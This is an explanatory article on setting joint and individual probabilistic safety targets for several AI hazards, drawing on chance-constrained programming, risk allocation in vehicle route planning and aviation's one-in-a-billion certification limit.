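# Setting Probabilistic Safety Targets for Several AI Hazards at Once

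## Separate limits and a shared limit: the probability theory

A probabilistic safety target is a limit on how likely a stated harm may be over a stated period. Engineers have long worked to such limits in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power, and researchers and regulators now discuss similar ones for advanced AI. A single AI system could lead to serious harm by several distinct routes, called hazards. It might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, it might escape its operators' control, or it might manipulate people on a large scale. Whoever sets the limits can cap the probability of each hazard separately or cap the probability that any of them occurs. The two approaches differ in how much risk they allow, how much they cost to meet and what evidence they require.

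Suppose a developer keeps the yearly probability of catastrophe below 1% for each of four hazards: biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation. Together, these limits guarantee only that the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is below 4%. The actual chance could be much lower, depending on how much the four catastrophes tend to occur together, which the separate limits don't specify.

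### Individual and joint targets

Write A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ for the events that hazard 1, hazard 2 and so on up to hazard m cause a catastrophe during the period. An individual target limits the probability of one hazard taken alone:

P(Aᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

A joint target limits the probability that at least one of them occurs:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₘ) ≤ ε

A joint target of 4% would let the developer accept a 4% probability of biological attack, provided the other hazards added no risk. Four individual targets of 1% are stricter, because they rule that out and still keep the probability that at least one hazard occurs within 4%. A joint target of 1% is stricter still, because no single hazard can be more likely than the event that at least one of them occurs.

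Operations research, the mathematics of planning, has its own form for these limits, the chance constraint: a requirement must hold with at least a stated probability. Let x stand for the decision, ξ for everything uncertain, and let fᵢ(x, ξ) ≤ 0 mean that requirement i holds. The individual and joint forms are then

P(fᵢ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − εᵢ, for each i

P(f₁(x, ξ) ≤ 0 and … and fₘ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

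These match the two targets above if hazard i occurs exactly when requirement i fails. The "or" becomes an "and" because avoiding every catastrophe means meeting every requirement. *Event Constrained Programming* (Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, 2025) makes this "and" explicit and treats the individual constraint as the case with a single requirement. It also allows other logical combinations of requirements. For example, a planner could limit the chance that two or more requirements fail at once.

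*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a survey by Geng and Xie (2019), misprints the individual constraint as P(fᵢ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≤ 1 − εᵢ. The second inequality should be ≥, which the survey uses where it links chance constraints to value at risk, a measure from finance. As printed, the constraint would require the requirement to fail at least a fraction εᵢ of the time, so a perfectly safe design would violate it.

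*Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) traces chance-constrained programming to a model that Charnes, Cooper and Symonds built for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The model scheduled the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil, for which demand depended on the weather. They first treated the weather as a malevolent, all-knowing opponent in a game, but found that this described weather poorly. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some conceivable cold spells would have required more oil than it could supply, and it had already fallen short several times. The modellers therefore wrote the policy as a rule that should hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

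*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the method as a general tool for planning over time under uncertainty, and *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) described it as allowing violations "up to specified probability limits". *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) studied a shared limit, which restricts the joint probability of several random events. Miller and Wagner's most tractable case assumed that the random quantities were independent, which let them turn the problem into an ordinary concave program that standard methods solve, according to *A Class of Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Programming Models with Joint Constraints*. Prékopa removed the independence assumption in 1970, according to *Pattern-Based Modeling and Solution of Probabilistically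 Constrained Optimization Problems* (Lejeune, 2010).

Separate limits always imply some ceiling on the total risk, but it may be higher than anyone would have chosen. Lejeune states the case for joint constraints slightly too strongly, saying that individual constraints secure a reliability level for each part of a system but none for the system as a whole.

### How separate probabilities bound the total

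For two hazards the arithmetic is familiar:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding the two probabilities double-counts the years in which both catastrophes occur, so the formula subtracts the probability of both once. Without the subtraction, the sum may be too high but is never too low.

The same holds for any number of hazards. Let N be the number of hazards that occur during the period. Now take a second quantity that equals 1 if at least one hazard occurs and 0 otherwise. It can never exceed N, so its average can never exceed the average of N. The average of the 0-or-1 quantity is the probability of at least one catastrophe. The average of N is the sum of the separate probabilities, since each hazard adds 1 to the count with its own probability. Hence

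P(A₁ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₘ)

This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, and it holds whether or not the hazards are independent. The total is also at least as large as the largest single probability, because whenever the most likely hazard occurs, at least one hazard has occurred. Narrowing the range further requires knowing how the hazards are related. The total equals the largest single probability if every other hazard occurs only in periods when the most likely one does, and it equals the sum of the probabilities if no two hazards ever occur in the same period.

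If each of the four hazards has a probability of exactly 1%, the probability that at least one occurs is between 1% and 4%. If they are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.99⁴, or 96.06%, so the chance of at least one is 3.94%. The union bound of 4% overstates this by 0.06 percentage points. At 1 in 10,000 each, the chance of at least one is 3.9994 in 10,000 if they are independent, and the bound is 4 in 10,000. The difference is roughly the number of pairs of hazards (six here) multiplied by the square of the single probability, so adding the probabilities of rare, independent hazards overstates the chance of at least one very little.

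Adding the probabilities of independent hazards closely approximates the chance that at least one occurs only if the sum is small, as well as each probability. For a hundred independent hazards at 1% each, the sum is 100%, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. This is not a practical concern with only four hazards and probabilities small enough for a regulator to tolerate.

How the hazards are grouped matters more. Geng and Xie note that a joint constraint is equivalent to one individual constraint on whichever requirement comes closest to failing, or fails by most. A joint target is therefore an individual target for the single event "some catastrophe on the list". Individual targets depend on how the hazards are divided, and AI developers do not all divide them the same way. If a regulator with 1% limits on four hazards splits cyberattack into attacks on power grids and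 attacks on hospitals, and gives each its own 1% limit, the ceiling on the total rises from 4% to 5% even though the danger is unchanged. A joint target covering the same hazards is unaffected by how they are divided, but neither kind of target covers a hazard left off the list.

The two also differ in what a developer must know. Individual targets require one probability per hazard, while calculating the exact total requires the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of hazards. Geng and Xie count this among the main obstacles in the field because the exact calculation is an integral over many uncertain quantities and is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known). The usual fallback is to simulate many random scenarios and count the failures. Four yes-or-no AI hazards have only sixteen combinations, so the computation would be trivial, but the inputs would be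 hard to obtain. A simulation of catastrophes that have never happened can only reflect what its builders assumed about how one makes another more likely. The union bound is appealing mainly because it doesn't need those assumptions.

### What overlap does to the total

The count N gives an exact account of when the union bound misleads. Divide the sum of the separate probabilities by the average number of hazards that occur in those years when at least one does, and the result is the true total:

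P(at least one) = [P(A₁) + … + P(Aₘ)] ÷ (average number that occur, given at least one)

If catastrophes never occur in the same year, the divisor is 1 and the bound is exact. If all four always occur together, the divisor is 4 and the bound is four times too high. The overstatement can't exceed the number of hazards. For the bound to be even twice too high, years with any catastrophe would have to average two, which is far more than mild correlation would produce.

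A common cause is a single failure that raises the probability of several hazards together. For AI, the standard example is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief could remove the safeguards against every kind of misuse at once. In an invented example with four hazards, theft has a 1% chance of happening in the year. Each hazard has a 20% chance of occurring if the theft happens and about a 0.81% chance if it doesn't, so the overall probability of each is 1%. The hazards are assumed to be independent of one another in either case. Theft makes each hazard about 25 times more likely, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.75%, only slightly lower than the 3.94% it would be if the hazards were fully independent.

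| How the four hazards relate (each at 1%) | At least one | Two or more | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 3.94% | 0.06% | 0.000001% |
| Theft of weights raises all four | 3.75% | 0.22% | 0.0016% |
| Always together | 1% | 1% | 1% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls and the chance of several at once rises. The probabilities of at least one, at least two, at least three and all four catastrophes always add up to the average of N, which is 4% when each hazard is fixed at 1%. So when overlap lowers the first probability, the other three must rise by the same total amount. In the theft example, the chance of at least one catastrophe drops by about a twentieth and the chance of two or more nearly quadruples.

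So overlap between catastrophes improves a developer's score under a joint target. If two developers have identical individual risks, the one whose catastrophes are more likely to happen together scores better. Someone who cares about whether a society could recover might well rank them the other way round. If simultaneous disasters are a particular concern, a separate limit on the probability of two or more catastrophes, of the kind Ovalle and colleagues allow for, would address them.

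### Meeting a joint target by handing out shares

A developer who must meet a joint target ε can treat it as a risk budget and divide it among the hazards, a method called Bonferroni allocation. Each hazard gets a share εᵢ, and the shares add up to no more than ε. If each hazard's probability stays within its share, the union bound guarantees that the probability of at least one hazard occurring is at most ε, however the hazards depend on each other. For a joint target of 1% and four hazards, equal shares are 0.25% each.

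Geng and Xie class the result as a "safe approximation", meaning that every plan that respects the shares also respects the joint target, but some plans that respect the joint target break the shares. The gap between the risk a rule permits and the smaller risk actually run is called conservatism. They add that this gap can persist even with independent requirements and the best possible shares. With four independent hazards and a 1% joint target, however, the exact allowance would be 0.2509% each instead of 0.25%, a difference too small for any developer to measure. The gap becomes large when the hazards overlap. For example, if all four were certain to occur together, each could run at the full 1%.

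A small data set in Lejeune illustrates all this. It has ten equally likely combinations of two uncertain quantities, which can be thought of as the demands on two systems. A plan sets a capacity for each system, and a system fails when demand exceeds its capacity. The joint requirement is that both systems hold with probability at least 70%, so the probability that at least one fails can be at most 30%. Real safety targets are far tighter, but ten scenarios are easy to check by hand. Four plans compare as follows.

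| Capacities | First fails | Second fails | Sum | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 and 9 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| 6 and 8 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 6 and 9 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With capacities of 4 and 8, each system is 70% reliable on its own but the pair is only 50% reliable, so a planner who checked each system separately against the 70% standard would wrongly approve the plan. Capacities of 4 and 9 meet the joint requirement because the first system also fails in the only scenario where the second does. But that plan would be rejected however the budget was divided, because its separate failure probabilities add up to 40%. Capacities of 6 and 8 pass only if the whole budget goes to the second system. Equal shares of 15% would allow only the last plan in the table, which carries a third of the permitted risk and requires more capacity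 than the joint requirement does.

Splitting a joint limit into separate limits can rule out every acceptable plan. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, construct a case in which two requirements depend on the same random quantity and always fail together. Suppose the joint limit is 1% and the shared failure has a probability of 0.8%, so the plan is acceptable. However the 1% is split, one requirement gets a limit of 0.5% or less, which the plan exceeds. They prove that, given enough data, every possible split rejects every available plan, even though some plans meet the joint limit. In a companion example, only one of the two requirements can fail under the true distribution, and splitting loses nothing as long as nearly all of the joint limit goes to that requirement.

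The choice of shares therefore matters, but there is no easy general way to choose them. Geng and Xie observe that most people use equal shares, which can be quite conservative when there are many requirements, and that optimizing the shares and the plan together is intractable in general. Researchers who plan routes for robots and vehicles have found ways to do it in their own setting. For AI hazards, the theft example suggests that overlap would make equal shares wasteful only if it were extreme. Waste is more likely to arise because some hazards cost far more to reduce than others, which equal shares don't reflect.

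### Expected harm

Probability is an awkward thing to total up, because the answer depends on overlap. Expected harm has no such trouble. It is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over outcomes, and if sᵢ is the average harm hazard i does when it occurs, then

expected harm = P(A₁) × s₁ + … + P(Aₘ) × sₘ

The expected total harm equals the sum of the separate expected harms under any pattern of dependence, for the same reason that the average of N was a plain sum. Suppose each of the four catastrophes has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is then 400 deaths a year in every row of the first table. That could mean a 4% chance of losing 10,000 people, if the catastrophes never coincide, or a 1% chance of losing 40,000, if they always do. The equality requires that the harms themselves add. If a cyberattack on hospitals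 made an epidemic deadlier, the sum would need a further term for the extra deaths.

A chance constraint, by contrast, depends only on whether a limit is crossed, not on how far. Critics within operations research made a broader complaint decades ago. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared the method with stochastic programming with recourse, in which a planner acts, sees what happens, then pays for a correction, and aims to minimize the immediate cost plus the expected cost of correction. It concluded that chance constraints are "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The criticism is strong for heating oil, since a shortfall of a million barrels costs far more to correct than a shortfall of one. It is weaker for catastrophes that nobody could correct afterwards, because there is no cost of correction to include.

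Expected harm also has weaknesses. It treats the 4% chance of 10,000 deaths and the 1% chance of 40,000 as equal, though many people would want to distinguish them. It also depends most on the least certain number in the calculation. A fifth hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people would have an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, 25 times that of the other four combined. A tenfold error in that one severity estimate would change the total far more than any work on the other hazards could. A probability limit requires only a judgement on whether an outcome is bad enough to count.

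### Severity, period and exposure

The target has to include that judgement. "Below 1%" is meaningless until someone specifies how much harm counts, over what period, and for what activity.

Severity comes first because it defines the event. A 1% limit on the chance of an attack that kills at least a thousand people is much stricter than a 1% limit on the chance of one that kills at least a million, and a developer can move from the weaker limit to the stricter one by changing only the wording. Hazards that share a joint target also need comparable severity levels. If the biological limit starts at a thousand deaths and the cyber limit at a billion dollars of damage, the union bound still applies, but it bounds the chance of a mixed set of events that nobody would have chosen to control.

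The same inequality applies to risk added up over time periods as to risk added up over hazards. A 1% yearly risk allows a total risk of up to 10% over ten years, or 9.6% if the years are independent. A "per model" target with no stated period could cover only the months before the next release or the whole time that copies of the model exist, which may be indefinite if the weights are published.

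The unit of exposure is whatever the limit applies to, such as one model, one company, one year of use by all customers, or the whole industry. A limit that looks strict for one developer can allow a large total risk. Ten developers that each meet a joint target of 4% a year could together create up to a 40% annual chance of catastrophe, or 34% if their risks are independent. A regulator concerned with the public's total risk from AI has to set a limit for the whole industry, then divide it among developers as well as hazards.

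## Robot and vehicle planning: dividing a risk budget at least cost

Engineers who write route-planning software for robots and vehicles routinely divide joint targets, and they have measured how different divisions affect the planned path. Wind, currents and sensor errors push a vehicle off its path, so no plan can rule out a collision. The operator can instead cap the probability of a collision over the whole trip. The software then divides that cap among the places and moments where a collision could happen, and some divisions allow much shorter paths than others.

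*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) presents a planner of this kind. Its main example is a small automated aircraft. A passenger might ask to fly from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, within 30 minutes, with at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

### From one limit to many safety margins

The planner first divides the trip into time steps and replaces each obstacle with a straight-sided shape. Avoiding a wall means being on the correct side of a line at every step. Avoiding a box means being beyond at least one of its four sides at every step, and the planner must choose which one. A ten-step trip past three boxes therefore has thirty requirements, and the operator's limit applies to the chance of breaking at least one of them.

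That chance is too hard to calculate exactly, so the planner gives each requirement its own share of the limit. Ono and colleagues call this risk allocation. It is Bonferroni allocation with shares that are not fixed in advance.

Each share then becomes a distance. Suppose the vehicle's position error, measured towards a wall, has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To keep the probability of crossing the wall at one step below δ, the planned path must stay at least this far away:

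margin = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A share of 1% requires a margin of 2.33σ, 0.1% requires 3.09σ and 0.01% requires 3.72σ, so each tenfold cut in risk adds less distance than the one before. Once the shares are fixed, the problem is deterministic, and the planner only has to find the path that minimizes its objective while staying outside the margins.

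Ono and colleagues explain why the shares matter using the example of a racing driver who wants the fastest lap with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. The driver could leave the same margin everywhere, but would finish sooner at the same total risk by cutting close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and staying well clear on the straight, where driving near the wall gains nothing.

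Geng and Xie observed that choosing the shares and the plan together is intractable in general. It is manageable here because the errors are normally distributed, the vehicle's motion is linear and the limit is below 50%. With a suitable cost function, the problem is then convex, so a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. Obstacles make the problem non-convex, because the vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't go through it. The planner has to search through the combinations of these choices, and Ono and colleagues found that computing time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

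### The cheapest split

A small example shows how best to divide a risk budget. Two hazards must share a budget of 1%, and holding hazard i to a probability of δᵢ costs cᵢ × ln(1/δᵢ), so each halving of a given hazard's risk costs the same amount. That amount is nine times as large for the first hazard (c₁ = 9) as for the second (c₂ = 1).

At the best split, moving a sliver of risk from one hazard to the other can't save anything. Cutting hazard i's probability slightly costs cᵢ/δᵢ per unit of probability, so this ratio must be the same for both hazards. The shares are therefore proportional to the costs:

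δᵢ = ε × cᵢ ÷ (c₁ + … + cₘ)

| Split | Share of expensive hazard | Share of cheap hazard | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5% | 0.5% | 53.0 |
| Best | 0.9% | 0.1% | 49.3 |
| Best split reversed by mistake | 0.1% | 0.9% | 66.9 |

The best split costs 7% less than equal shares. To get the same saving with equal shares, the operator would have to raise the whole budget from 1% to about 1.44%. With this cost formula, the saving is 3.7 whatever the budget, so it becomes a smaller share of the total cost as the budget tightens and the total rises. With four hazards and a 1% budget, equal shares cost at most about 30% more than the best split, however unevenly the costs are spread across the hazards.

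The last row shows that confusing the expensive hazard with the cheap one costs 13.9 more than using equal shares, nearly four times what the correct split saves.

### Moving unused risk to where it helps

A vehicle planner rarely has a cost formula this simple, because the cost of a share depends on the whole path. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives a procedure called iterative risk allocation, which finds good shares by trial.

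1. Give every requirement an equal share and plan the best path.
2. Find the requirements that bind, meaning that the path runs right along their safety margin. The others have slack, and the actual probability of breaking them is below their share.
3. Cut each slack share part of the way down to the actual probability.
4. Add up the freed risk and divide it equally among the binding requirements.
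5. Plan the path again, and repeat until the cost stops improving.

Suppose a 1% risk budget covers four stretches of wall, with 0.25% for each. The path touches its margin only at the corner, and the actual probability of a crash is 0.05% at each of the other three stretches. Lowering those three shares halfway to the actual probability, to 0.15% each, frees 0.3 percentage points for the corner, whose share rises to 0.55%. If σ is one metre, the margin at the corner shrinks from 2.81 to 2.54 metres, and the vehicle can pass closer to the wall there.

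No round can make the plan worse. The old path stays within the reduced shares, because they remain above the actual risk at those stretches, and a larger share at the corner only adds options. But the procedure can stop too early, because once every requirement binds, it has no slack left to move, even if different shares would allow a better plan.

In practice this seems to matter little. Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a conference paper from later the same year, compares the procedure with two versions of a general-purpose optimization method on 237 random control problems. One of those versions is certain to reach the best shares eventually. After 300 rounds, which took 26 to 31 seconds, the two versions had average costs of 0.0978 and 0.0957. Iterative risk allocation reached an average of 0.0906 in a third of a second. It did worse on a few problems, but by less than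 0.01.

The procedure also needs a starting path that respects every share, which can be hard to find in a cluttered space. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) avoids this problem by moving spare risk to requirements that the current path breaks. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, applied risk reallocation to two spacecraft meeting in orbit, where the software also decides how strongly to correct deviations. Better shares allowed the approaching craft's final position to vary more without breaking the joint limit. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) instead fixes the shares beforehand because this keeps every constraint linear, which simplifies the calculations both before and during operation.

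### What equal shares cost in practice

Ono and colleagues measured the difference in a simulation. In each of 100 runs, they placed a box at random in a unit square, and a vehicle had to cross the square in ten steps with at most a 1% chance of a collision. They measured cost as steering effort, which roughly tracks fuel use, and estimated the true collision probability of each plan from a million simulated trips.

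| Method | Collision probability (1% allowed) | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| Optimized shares | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25.0 s |
| Optimized shares, with corrections along the way | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Sampling, 100 scenarios | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

Dividing the risk budget equally left 98% of the permitted risk unused, but the plans used only 8 to 9% more fuel than the optimized ones, because a vehicle can greatly reduce its risk by travelling slightly farther. Ono and colleagues write that optimizing takes twice as long as using equal shares, but their averages imply about 60 times as long, or 130 times with corrections along the way.

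Over-caution worsened the plan much more in the 2008 technical report, where Ono and Williams planned dives for an underwater vehicle that maps the floor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle should stay as close to the seafloor as possible, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it during 20 time steps. An older method spread the risk evenly and used a much looser bound than the union bound. Its plan had a collision probability below 0.001% and an average altitude score of 99.3. Iterative risk allocation produced a plan with a 3.7% collision probability and a score of 55.2, and took about two seconds longer to compute. The older method's score was 80% higher, partly because of its loose bound and partly because it divided the risk equally.

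Costs can also jump when the risk cap tightens. In another test from the 2014 paper, a vehicle had to cross a room with an obstacle in it. With a 10% cap on collision risk, the planner sent it through a narrow gap beside the wall at a cost of 1.21. With a 1% cap, the gap was too risky, and the detour cost 3.64. Tightening the cap to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84. Someone who tested only small changes around the 1% cap would conclude that reducing risk adds little cost and would miss the shortcut available at 10%.

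### The risk that stays unused

Even the best division of a risk budget leaves some of it unused if failures overlap, but for vehicles the unused part is usually small. Ono and colleagues planned one route with the collision probability capped at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. In ten million simulated trips, the collision probabilities were 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%, so about 4 to 5% of each budget went unused. They explain that the failures hardly overlap because hitting one obstacle at one moment doesn't usually mean hitting another.

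Adjusting the shares can't help at the other extreme, where requirements always fail together, as in the example from Chen and colleagues. They also point out that, outside special cases such as the normal distribution, the cost of a share can vary so irregularly that searching for the best split is impractical.

The same route-planning test revealed a different kind of gap in the guarantee. One planned path appeared to cut across an obstacle, because the limit applied only at the time steps and nothing constrained the vehicle between them. Ono and colleagues say that slightly tighter constraints would fix this.

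Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, study controllers that replan at every step and update the shares while the vehicle is moving. Shares fixed in advance tend to make such a controller too cautious, because the best division changes with the vehicle's situation. The controller must also set how strongly it reacts to future disturbances, and choosing the reactions and the shares together is not a convex problem. The usual method alternates between the two, improving one while holding the other fixed, but they note that this may never converge even to a locally best plan. Their method prepares a set of reaction rules beforehand, then picks one rule and the shares in a single calculation, using an approximation to the normal distribution that commercial solvers can handle. They validated it on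 a path-planning problem.

### Alternatives to adding up probabilities

Sampling avoids the union bound. The planner draws random disturbances, simulates the trip under each one and looks for the lowest-cost path that fails in no more than the permitted fraction of scenarios. Overlapping failures count only once. But because the planner chooses its path after seeing the scenarios, it tends to find one that avoids failure in those scenarios and fails more often in others. In the box experiment, the sampled plans met the 1% limit on their own 100 scenarios but failed 12.4% of the time on fresh ones. In Monterey Bay, a plan based on 20 scenarios had an 8.5% collision probability against a limit of 5%, and took eight minutes to compute for a dive lasting 100 seconds. More scenarios would help, but Ono and colleagues needed over an hour and a quarter to solve a single box problem with 300 scenarios,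 and their computer ran out of memory with 1,000.

The planner can also limit the largest violation across all the requirements, measured as a number that is negative when every requirement holds with room to spare. The average of this number over the worst 1% of cases must be zero or less. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk. If failures had a probability above 1%, they would fill the worst 1% of cases and the average would be positive, so any plan that passes also meets the 1% joint limit.

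This method can account for failures that coincide. Suppose again that two requirements always fail together, with probability 0.8%, and that they overshoot the limit by 0.1 units when they fail and clear it by 0.9 otherwise. The worst 1% of cases then contains 0.8 points of failures and 0.2 points of safe cases, so the average violation is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1. The plan passes, although it would fail under every split of the budget. If failures overshoot by 0.3 and safe cases clear the limit by only 0.7, the average is +0.1 and the plan fails, even though its failure probability is still 0.8%. Chen and colleagues prove that each method can reject every plan in a case where the other finds the best one. The worst-violation method also requires a common scale for different kinds of violation, and they found no efficient way to choose the best scale.

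Some problems can be solved exactly if the planner treats a set of recorded scenarios as the true distribution and lets the solver choose in which ones the plan may fail. Chen and colleagues did this for deliveries from five factories, using 50 demand scenarios. The median solving time rose from half a second for 10 distribution centres to 16 seconds for 50. Allowing for a very small error in the recorded distribution raised the median for 50 centres to 167 seconds, although problems with larger allowances took less than a second.

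An operator could also replace the cap on failure probability with a penalty for failure, then minimize expected harm plus the cost of the trip. Ono and colleagues tested three penalties for hitting the box. With a penalty of 1, the planner went straight through the box in every run, because the detour cost more than the penalty. Depending on where the box was, the collision probability ranged from 9.6% to 100% with a penalty of 10 and from 0.9% to 12% with a penalty of 100. None of the three penalties kept the probability below a stated level, though Ono and colleagues consider penalties useful when the operator cares mainly about the loss from a failure.

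### What carries over to AI hazards

The rule for the cheapest split isn't specific to vehicles. If an extra million dollars of safety work would reduce the probability of a biological attack more than that of a cyberattack, a developer with a joint target could meet it more cheaply by giving the biological hazard a smaller share of the risk budget and the cyber hazard a larger one. The developer only has to compare the effects of extra spending at the current shares. The room with the narrow gap shows the limits of such comparisons, since a developer might also have to choose between very different strategies, such as publishing a model's weights or keeping them private.

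Reallocating slack is more dangerous, because it depends on knowing the actual risk. In the example with four stretches of wall, suppose the planner estimated the crash probability at each of the three slack stretches as 0.05% when it was actually 0.2%. Before the reallocation, the probabilities added up to 0.85%, within the 1% budget. Afterwards, the probability at the corner rises to 0.55% and the total to 1.15%, which exceeds the budget. A vehicle planner can calculate the slack from a known distribution of errors. A developer who believes that its model adds almost nothing to the risk of cyberattack has only an estimate, which could easily be off by a factor of four.

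Vehicle planners can often use a much smaller safety margin if they know how their errors are distributed. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg mention the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality for planners who know only the average and spread of the errors. Holding a crash probability to 0.1% with this inequality requires a margin of 31.6σ, compared with 3.09σ for a normal distribution. For an AI catastrophe that has never happened, nobody has even a reliable average or spread.

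The cost curves are just as uncertain. If halving a hazard's risk doubled the cost of controlling it, so that the cost was cᵢ/δᵢ, the least costly shares in the two-hazard example would be 0.75% and 0.25%, for a total cost of 1,600. The 0.9% and 0.1% split would cost 2,000, the same as equal shares. A developer could rank its hazards correctly by cost and still save nothing with an unequal split. If it ranked them wrongly, it could spend far more than with equal shares, as in the reversed split. Equal shares are wasteful for a vehicle with a well-understood engine and steering system, but they are a reasonable default for a developer who can't yet say which hazards are expensive to reduce.

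Vehicle planners also share a risk budget only among failures of similar importance. For the passenger aircraft, Ono and colleagues set three separate caps: 10% for using the wrong runway or airport, 10% for missing the scenic region and 0.01% for entering a no-fly zone. The planner could move risk freely within each group, but it couldn't accept a higher risk of entering a no-fly zone in return for a lower risk of missing the scenic region. In three simulated flights, its plans had about a 0.003% chance of entering a no-fly zone. They cost 11 to 14% more than the plans of a planner that ignored uncertainty, which had a 23 to 37% chance of entering one. An AI regulator could group hazards by severity in the same way.

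Several operators can also share one budget. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, proposed a market in which the price of risk rises or falls until the vehicles' total demand for risk equals the budget. Each vehicle's demand can be calculated without information about the other vehicles' costs. A regulator could in principle use such a market to sell AI developers shares of an industry-wide risk budget without knowing each developer's safety costs, but it would still have to check whether each developer stayed within the share it bought.

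## Aircraft certification: one in a billion for each failure

Aviation regulators also divided a total risk into shares, but they gave every failure the same share and guessed how many failures there would be. The resulting limit, often quoted in debates about AI, is that each catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems should have a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Pike (2010) calls the number part of the folklore of safety-critical systems. The number comes from a short calculation that British regulators made around the time of Concorde.

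### From the accident record to the limit

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how manufacturers can show that an aircraft is safe enough, gives the history of the one-in-a-billion limit. The limit applies to a "failure condition", a dangerous state of the aircraft that one or more failures or errors can cause, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud. The calculation has five steps.

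1. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. The regulators roughly estimated that 10% of them resulted from hazards in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours.
3. They therefore capped the probability of all catastrophic system failures together at 1 in 10 million per hour.
4. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
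5. They divided the total equally, which gave each condition 1 in a billion.

This is Bonferroni allocation with ε = 10⁻⁷, m = 100 and εᵢ = ε/m = 10⁻⁹. The regulators assumed the value of m, whereas the route planners know how many requirements they have.

The joint target came first. The Concorde standard capped the probability of all catastrophic conditions together but set no number for a single one. The regulators then found that analysing every hazard to prove the total was, in the FAA's words, "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". A draft rule that an advisory committee sent to the agency in 2002, in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis Harmonization and Technology Update*, explains that nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the total until someone had analysed all its systems together. With a fixed share for each condition, a manufacturer can assess one condition at a time.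 The draft calls the figure of 100 "somewhat arbitrary" and adds that the regulators apparently also assumed that they could foresee every contributing condition and that less severe ones would add little to the risk of catastrophe.

The agency adopted the number in the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), as the meaning of "extremely improbable" in its regulations.

The starting figure is less certain than the derivation suggests. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, which he says regulators tightened to one per 10 million because the objective should improve safety. The FAA's derivation reaches the same total, but there it holds new aircraft to the existing rate, while in Vincent's it is a fourfold improvement.

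### A different count for small aircraft

The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), the equivalent guidance for small aircraft, repeats the calculation with different inputs. It uses the rate of fatal accidents in poor visibility for single-engine aircraft weighing under 6,000 pounds.

| Step | Large aircraft | Small single-engine aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per flight hour | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
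| Portion due to systems | 10% | 10% |
| Total for all systems | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Assumed number of conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Limit for each condition | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

The limit for each condition is a thousand times looser for the small aircraft. A factor of 100 comes from their worse accident record, and a factor of 10 from the FAA assuming fewer conditions. If the FAA had assumed 100 conditions for small aircraft too, each limit would have been 1 in 10 million.

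Under the small-aircraft guidance, a high-performance aircraft with many complex systems and considerably more than the assumed ten catastrophic conditions may have to meet a stricter limit, closer to the one for a heavier class. The FAA leaves this to judgement and doesn't ask the manufacturer to divide the total by the actual number of conditions.

### If the count is wrong

Suppose a large aircraft has 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit. The total is 3 in 10 million per hour, three times the original cap, even though every condition complies. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 1 in a billion. If all 300 conditions used that allowance, the total would be 9 in 10 million per hour, almost the rate of severe accidents from all causes in the 1960s.

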